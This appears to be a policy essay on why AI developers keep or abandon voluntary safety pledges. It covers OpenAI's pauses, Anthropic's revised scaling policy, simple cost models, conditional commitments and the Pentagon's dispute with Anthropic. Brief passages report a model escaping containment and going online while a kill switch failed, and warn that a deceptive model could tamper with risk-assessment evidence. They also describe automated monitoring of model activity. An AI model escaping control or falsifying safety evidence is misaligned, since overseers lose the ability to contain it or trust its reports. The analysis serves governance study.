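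OpenAI resumed AI training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had by then cut off all internet access for frontier training.

OpenAI's September pause is better evidence that a procedure can stop a company than what happened in August, because no public disaster forced OpenAI to act. It had written down what had to be true for the training to be safe, so once the model got online, it was hard to deny that its safety argument had failed. But the company was still under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face and might have reacted less strongly a year earlier. Its emergency controls were also unreliable. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that its kill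 switch failed.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts if the system goes down. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safeguards, including a review before staff can use a new model and another before its release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of this type, though it still calls a full safety case an aspiration.

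All of this is only weeks or months old. The executives who rejected the two employees' warnings had a release date to meet, and OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that its new reviews can delay an important launch.

### What ends a habit

A company can end a habit by breaking up the team that practices it. OpenAI did so in 2024 with its Superalignment team, which worked on superhuman AI. After the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left (NZ Herald), OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Some of their research continued, but no team was left to ask for the computing power OpenAI had promised. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for very advanced AI, also left that October, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company was redeploying other staff.

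Breaking up a safety team makes it cheaper for a company to break its pledge later. In the earlier example, the company kept its pledge because changing its internal routines would have cost $8 million. If an unrelated reorganisation eliminates the safety team, that cost disappears and breaking the pledge becomes $5 million cheaper than keeping it, even though nobody decided to abandon the pledge.

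A reorganisation can have a similar effect without removing anyone. If the people who test models start reporting to the executive in charge of launches, they may find it harder to ask for a delay, even if every test stays on the checklist.

Tight schedules can also make safety tests less thorough. In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. In spring 2024 its safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4 Omni could launch in May, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* says the tests took one week and quotes an anonymous source: "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners.

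The company did run the tests, so an outsider checking its promises could have counted this one as kept. But the launch date was already fixed, so a worrying result would have had to overturn a launch that everyone expected. Rushed testing can also become routine. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, when they had previously had months.

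Automation could make safety work more durable in some ways. OpenAI's monitoring starts with software that checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. Automated monitoring can continue when employees quit or join a competitor, and it can check far more activity than people could. But a manager who wants less scrutiny may need only one engineer to make the system less sensitive, whereas weakening a team's work means persuading many people, any of whom might object or report it.

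Anthropic also plans to collect records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including staff misconduct. The company warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that a deceptive model could then tamper with the evidence. The company might still publish signed reports on time, even if the signers could no longer tell whether they were true.

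## Commercial reasons to abandon a pledge when no regulator is watching

Internal routines make a pledge harder to drop, but a large enough commercial advantage can outweigh them. In the earlier comparison, a company keeps a pledge while the cost of keeping it (*c*) is less than the expected loss from being caught breaking it (*pL*) plus the cost of changing its routines (*k*). A regulator can raise both *p* and *L*, so a company may abandon a pledge when the regulator is removed, even if nothing else has changed.

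### What a regulator adds

Suppose that *c* is $100 million and *k* is $10 million. A regulator inspects the company, so *p* is 0.5. A company caught in a breach would lose $120 million through the reactions of customers, employees and investors, and another $100 million in fines and legal costs, so *L* is $220 million. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of a breach is

0.5 × 220 + 10 = 120

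This is more than 100, so the company keeps its pledge. If the government then abolishes the regulator, the fines disappear and *L* falls to 120. Only employees, journalists and watchdog groups are left to discover a breach, and *p* falls to 0.3. The sum becomes

0.3 × 120 + 10 = 46

The company now saves $54 million by breaking its pledge. The figures are invented, but they show that the regulator supplied both the penalty and the detection. Losing either one would have been enough to sink the pledge:

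| | With fines (*L* = 220) | Without fines (*L* = 120) |
|---|---|---|
| With inspectors (*p* = 0.5) | 120: keeps the pledge | 70: breaks it |
| Without inspectors (*p* = 0.3) | 76: breaks it | 46: breaks it |

With *p* at 0.3, the company's private losses would have to exceed $300 million, two and a half times their original size, to fill the gap. If they stayed at $120 million, outsiders would need a better than 75% chance of catching a breach. Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company could raise *p*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls such access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

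The United States has never had a federal AI regulator like the one in the example. Biden's Order 14110 let officials see more of what companies were doing, but it set no penalty for releasing a dangerous model. Revoking it therefore lowered *p* more than *L*, and California and EU law still provide some of both. Even so, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, treats companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems and the one with the weakest institutional design.

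### How the cost rises as rivals leave

A company that delays a model for safety tests loses few customers if its competitors are running the same tests, but it may lose many if they have stopped. The business a company loses by keeping a pledge therefore depends on how many rivals still keep the same one.

Four hypothetical companies have made the same pledge, and no regulator oversees them. Keeping it costs each company $40 million if all four keep it, plus $20 million for every rival that has dropped it. Company A expects to lose $35 million by breaking the pledge, B $55 million, C $75 million and D $95 million.

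A drops the pledge at once, because keeping it costs $40 million and A expects to lose only $35 million by breaking it. That raises the cost for the others to $60 million, and B leaves. C leaves when the cost reaches $80 million. D leaves at $100 million, although it would have paid more than twice the original cost to keep its word. If A had expected to lose $45 million by breaking the pledge, no company would have left.

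In this example, the least committed company decides the outcome for all four. Real companies can't see one another's figures, so they may also leave because they expect a rival to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected.

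### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and what replaced it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company giving up a costly promise for this reason. Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy set capability levels, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

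The company defined the earlier packages in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. In May 2025 it put the third package, ASL-3, into effect, including software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic applied these safeguards without being certain that its models had crossed the relevant threshold, and it says the cost was reasonable. So the pledge changed the company's conduct while *c* was moderate.

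Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. But Williams and Freund point out that a much higher security standard, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

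The difference is greatest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither outsiders nor the developer's own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. For its own work at that stage, Anthropic plans security research, central records of development, tests of the model's behaviour and published reports. It writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced."

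In place of the general promise to pause, version 3.0 contains three conditional commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
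| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

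"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

None of the three covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. In such a race Anthropic has no significant lead and cannot say that every competitor is safe, so it has not promised to delay anything. Yet it gave this danger as its reason for rewriting the policy. The danger is also likely, since Amodei writes that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

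### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems. One was that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

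Another problem was what the company called "an anti-regulatory political climate." It had never expected to manage the most dangerous models alone. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped governments would see the danger and help coordinate the expensive safeguards by the time they became necessary. Instead, federal policy turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's last reason was that the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the still undefined safeguards so loosely that it was certain to comply, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

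Competition can give a company a reason to abandon a pledge. Anthropic formally argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive was blunter in a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

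Besides watching and fining the company, a government can therefore help a pledge last by making competitors bear the same costs, which keeps *c* down. The first example left this out. Anthropic complained that nobody was making its rivals bear those costs, not that officials had stopped watching it.

### Was it right to give up the pledge?

Whether a company should pause depends largely on whether its pause would persuade others to slow down. A commenter on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives a numerical argument against pausing alone. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well when it builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, it would expect stepping aside to make the world more dangerous.

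The calculation changes if a pause might influence the rival. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 95% if both companies slowed down, and let *s* be the chance that the rival responds to a pause by slowing down too. A pause is then the better choice if

95*s* + 60(1 − *s*) > 80

which requires *s* to be above about 57%. Anthropic evidently thought the true figure was much lower. Williams and Freund consider its worry about falling behind reasonable, but they also think that a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act.

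Another problem with the argument is that every company can use it. If two companies each believe they are the safer one, both will race, and at least one of them is mistaken. Outsiders cannot easily tell which.

The old policy was flawed too, because it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Williams and Freund explain that such a declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. With thresholds as vague as the biological one, a company under commercial pressure could have delayed that declaration for a long time without saying anything false. Under version 3.0, admitting that a model is dangerous has milder consequences for Anthropic, and Williams and Freund expect it to disclose more in its new reports than other developers do.

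Anthropic could have kept more of the pledge than it did. It acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen," so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises that it could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. They also worry that the many other companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding anything in return.

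They also objected that a company that sees a collective action problem should be campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic did so later in the year. In September Amodei called for common limits on the pace of AI development, and in November he set out principles for a federal law.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework. The clause states that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards," OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

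OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it is well ahead or its rivals behave well. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's requirements stay in force but Anthropic's promises to delay do not. This difference could matter more than the wording of the safeguards, since AI companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Williams and Freund describe the same difference between two versions of Anthropic's own policy. The earlier version started with strict safeguards that the company could relax if others were lax, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs.

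OpenAI's clause could still lower standards step by step. If a careless developer releases a model with few safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own until they are only slightly better. A third company with a similar clause could then relax its safeguards by comparison with OpenAI's. Both companies could truthfully say that they added little to the existing risk, but the least careful developer would have set the standard for all of them. OpenAI also judges for itself whether its conditions have been met.

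### Pledges made to keep legislation away

Some pledges become less useful to a company when a law becomes less likely. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argue that companies restrain themselves partly to forestall legislation. Organising and lobbying for a law is expensive for the public, so if companies voluntarily provide enough of what the law would achieve, the remaining benefit is not worth a campaign.

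A simplified version shows how much they have to offer. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, a campaign costs 30 and succeeds with probability *s*, and voluntary measures already provide *v* of the benefit. The public campaigns only if

*s*(100 − *v*) > 30

If a campaign is certain to succeed, companies must provide 70 to prevent it. They need to provide only 40 if the chance of success, *s*, is 0.5, and nothing once *s* drops to 0.3. A president who opposes regulation can therefore weaken a pledge without mentioning it, by making a law less likely.

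Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater. The measure is indirect, since people in states with many conservationists may also pressure factories as customers and neighbours.

In 1999 and 2000 the FTC was investigating online advertising companies that tracked people across websites, and Congress was considering privacy laws. The companies formed the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members promised to tell people about the tracking and let them opt out. In 2001 the FTC's new chairman announced that the agency would enforce existing law instead of asking Congress for a new one. According to *Many Failures*, a 2011 history of privacy self-regulation by Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon,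 the initiative began with 12 members and had two by 2002. It grew again later in the decade, when the FTC became interested in tracking again.

The collapse of internet companies in 2000 and 2001 also caused many advertising firms to fail or merge, so politics cannot explain the loss of all ten members. The later recovery in membership is stronger evidence of political influence, because it began when regulators returned to the subject.

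AI companies fit this pattern only in part. The signatories of the White House pledges had less regulation to forestall once Trump took office. But Anthropic asked for a federal law and OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, which companies trying to prevent regulation do not usually do. A company that expects to take expensive precautions regardless benefits if the law makes its competitors take them too.

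### Evidence from industries with and without inspectors

Companies in the American chemical industry made joint promises that nobody enforced. Their trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required every member to adopt codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities, but did not expel members for failing to follow them.

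Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 factories owned by some 1,500 companies. They compared the toxic waste each factory reported to the government with their estimate of what a factory of its size and industry would release. Pollution was falling across the industry, but members' factories improved more slowly than non-members'. Companies that polluted more for their industry were also more likely to be members, which suggests that some cared more about improving their reputation than about reducing pollution.

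Members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. But in 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result with a method designed to deal with that problem. They estimated that membership raised a factory's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar factories outside the programme.

In a separate study that year, the same two researchers found that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and kills its workers, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. The same contrast may apply to AI. A company has good commercial reasons to keep a promise to protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable property, but a promise to hold back a dangerous model mainly protects other people.

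Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied what makes such promises work in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some plants had committed to finding and reporting their own violations under a federal programme that offered lower penalties in return. They were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

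Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. This complicates the inequality at the beginning of this section, which counts a dollar of expected fines the same as a dollar of expected bad publicity. A threat may lead managers to promise whatever will satisfy the regulator, whereas regular inspection helps sincere managers keep their promises. Still, the plants in this study kept their promises best under a regulator that already had the power to inspect them, and AI companies have made their pledges without such a regulator.

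### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches human values and intentions), and that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

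The inequality does not predict such a delay. Anthropic had not publicly promised to wait, so nobody could have accused it of a breach if it had started on time. Either its leaders thought waiting was right, or they expected benefits that the inequality leaves out, such as better protection against theft. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that good practices spread because job candidates who turn down other companies tell them why. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that stays at the front to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to go faster.

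The six-week delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

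Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next, as an experiment. Amodei wants a law that would require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put both ideas through the same group's model, so their figures and Lifland's are not independent:

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
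|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | 37 days until superintelligence |
| Longer wait for every new model | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones (60–90 days) | 126 days until superintelligence (60 days) |

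The 14-day rule achieves more because it applies each time a better model arrives, at a stage when models do much of the research. It would also put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if rivals did not adopt it, and the company has so far called it only an experiment.

A short delay may still improve safety if the company uses it to fix its security. But outsiders can't easily check what the company gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a public deception.

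Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have been reacting to other things, but they did not seem to treat the delay as a serious loss.

Rivals had also been slowing down. OpenAI had paused some of its training twice since August, and one commenter estimated that its safety problems had set it back by about as much time as Anthropic was now giving up. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day of Amodei's announcement, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's delay therefore came when *c* was unusually low. The delay shows that a company will sometimes make a modest sacrifice voluntarily, but not that it would make a large one while its rivals pressed ahead. Amodei wrote in the same essay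 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable."

### When conditional commitments work

If a company drops a pledge mainly because its rivals might not keep it, a conditional commitment seems like the natural remedy. Suppose two companies each earn $3 billion a year if both hold back and $1 billion if neither does. If only one holds back, it earns nothing and the other earns $4 billion. When one company commits unconditionally, its rival earns more by racing ahead than by holding back, so it races. If the first company instead promises to hold back only as long as the rival does, the rival can earn $4 billion a year only until the first company starts racing too, and then its earnings fall to $1 billion.

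How long that while lasts is crucial. Let *g* be what the rival gains each year by cheating before anyone responds, *l* what it loses each year afterwards, and *T* the number of years until the response. As in the discussion of reputation, let δ be the value of next year's income relative to this year's. Cheating does not pay if

δ^*T* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*)

In the example, *g* is 1 and *l* is 2, so the right-hand side is one third. With δ at 0.9, the agreement can survive even if cheating goes undiscovered for ten years. With δ at 0.5, as it might be for an executive who expects the race to end soon, the agreement can survive only if cheating is discovered within about 19 months. That limit falls to five months if the lead is so valuable that cheating brings in an extra $6 billion a year. If a few months of secret work could produce a lead that nobody can ever close, no later response would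 deter a company from cheating.

Companies therefore need to be able to check on one another quickly. Anthropic recognised this when it floated a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said the leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, the pause would also have to be simultaneous and cover developers in several countries. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down," and a company that doesn't want to pause could set conditions it expects nobody to meet.

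Ways to check whether developers are keeping their pledges hardly exist yet, so the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the government to help develop them. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses of that summer were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier." Evaluators could provide some of that verification if every major developer had them, but those inside a single developer can show only that it is keeping its own pledge.

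If a company pledges to hold back only when every competitor does, a single refusal releases it from the pledge, and may release the others too. Requiring only the three or four closest competitors to join is safer, provided the rest are too far behind to take the lead. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that an agreement among American companies would be enough, because they think making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

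Even companies willing to slow down may not do so if each waits for evidence that the others have. All of them can then keep their conditional promises while none slows down. To avoid this, they need a common starting date or one company to go first. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But they did not set a date on which all four would begin. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that their proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation.

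Conditional commitments don't help if safeguards would be too expensive for a company even without competition, or if nobody knows how to build them. That seems to be true of the highest security standard, which RAND thought would need government help.

An agreement among competitors also carries a legal risk, because American antitrust law generally forbids companies to agree to restrict what they produce. A joint promise to release fewer or weaker models could look like such a restriction. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support." Companies can each publish a conditional promise without negotiating it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but a promise with a shared start date, agreed limits and mutual inspection would be legally safer with the government's permission.

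## How a president can prop up or punish company pledges

A president can make it legally safer for companies to slow down together, but can also penalise a company that holds back alone. Company pledges therefore depend on politics more than they appear to. Companies made the 2023 commitments because Biden asked for them, and in his June 2026 order Trump asked for another voluntary promise, to give the government early access to certain models. In the earlier comparison, a president can lower the cost of keeping a pledge (*c*) by favouring companies that keep it, or raise *c* by taking business away from them.

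The Trump administration used both approaches in 2026. In February it tried to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of its models. Seven months later it asked six companies, including Anthropic, for new safety promises.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed uses that Anthropic restricts for ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through software or see how the military used Claude.

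The limits caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses."

Before the dispute became public, Anthropic had already given up most of its remaining restrictions. It kept the two it cared about most, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

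### The threats and the designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Biden had relied on the same Act for Order 14110. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

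Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic," which covered even work unrelated to defence.

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had called Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat in a memo dated 2 March. On 4 March, Michael e-mailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

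### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law Hegseth had used, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, did not apply to Anthropic.

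Michael's four-page memo contained the government's entire justification. In it, he attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

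The Washington court reached the opposite decision on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the 2018 law before that court defines risk more broadly, covering "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority decided that good intentions were no defence, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

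Anthropic argued that it has no way to switch off a model it has delivered. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

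Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other terms, such as "sabotage", show that Congress had deception in mind, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two rulings left the government's measures in different positions:

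| Measure | Effect | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's announcement of 27 February | Stopped federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement the same day | Stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
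| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | The Washington court upheld it |

Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

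The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the Washington majority attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. But neither court held that a company can insist on its limits and still keep its contract, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The First Amendment therefore gives much more protection to a company that argues for its pledge in public than to one that loses a customer by keeping it.

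### The price of refusing the Pentagon

The contract itself was a minor loss. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion run-rate revenue that Anthropic reported that February. But Anthropic estimated that the wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," at least twenty times the contract's yearly value.

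More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's first order came within a month and limited the damage. Anthropic still says the dispute has cost it billions, according to Defense News, though no such loss is visible in its fast-growing revenue.

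Anthropic kept the two limits despite this threat, although it dropped its promise to pause on the day Amodei met Hegseth. Lin's account does not connect the two decisions. The limits applied to a few uses by one customer, while a pause could have halted the company's main business. The limits were also precise and the threat came with a deadline, so any retreat would have been obvious. A company can more easily keep a narrow, precise promise than a broad one whose cost depends on its rivals.

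The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during a battle. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations," in the words of AFPI fellow Joel Thayer. That is a good reason to switch to another supplier, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier. But it doesn't justify making other military contractors stop using Claude for unrelated work, such as a boot supplier's accounting.

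Anthropic's limits probably did little to restrict what the military can do with AI, because OpenAI, xAI and later Google accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk a designation of its own. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other companies may avoid making such promises, which outsiders could not detect by counting broken pledges.

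Few companies could have resisted as Anthropic did. It had billions of dollars in other revenue and a new model, Mythos, that the government wanted. Lin cites April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence contractors might have lost its customers before a judge could help.

### The order against state AI laws

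A president can also weaken pledges by attacking the laws that make them enforceable. The most important is California's SB 53, which turns a large developer's published safety framework into a legal duty. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Congress had declined to override those laws itself, and in July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill.

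An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump had to use indirect tools:

- The attorney general was to create a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflicted with the administration's policy.
- The Commerce Department was to list the most burdensome state laws within 90 days and make states that had them ineligible for certain federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
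- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

SB 53 was an obvious target because disclosure is central to it, and the order required the Commerce Department to look for laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

A lawsuit on those grounds would have some chance of succeeding. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. California could reply that SB 53 covers tests and safety procedures, not opinions on controversial speech. Another argument suggested in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to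 California's rules on pork from other states.

The threat to withhold money is weaker, at least for California. The broadband programme gave the state about $1.9 billion to spend over several years, which is roughly 0.6% of one year's state budget of about $320 billion. The order threatened only the part left over after the state had paid for building networks. A small rural state would have more reason to worry. States could also argue in court that Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants.

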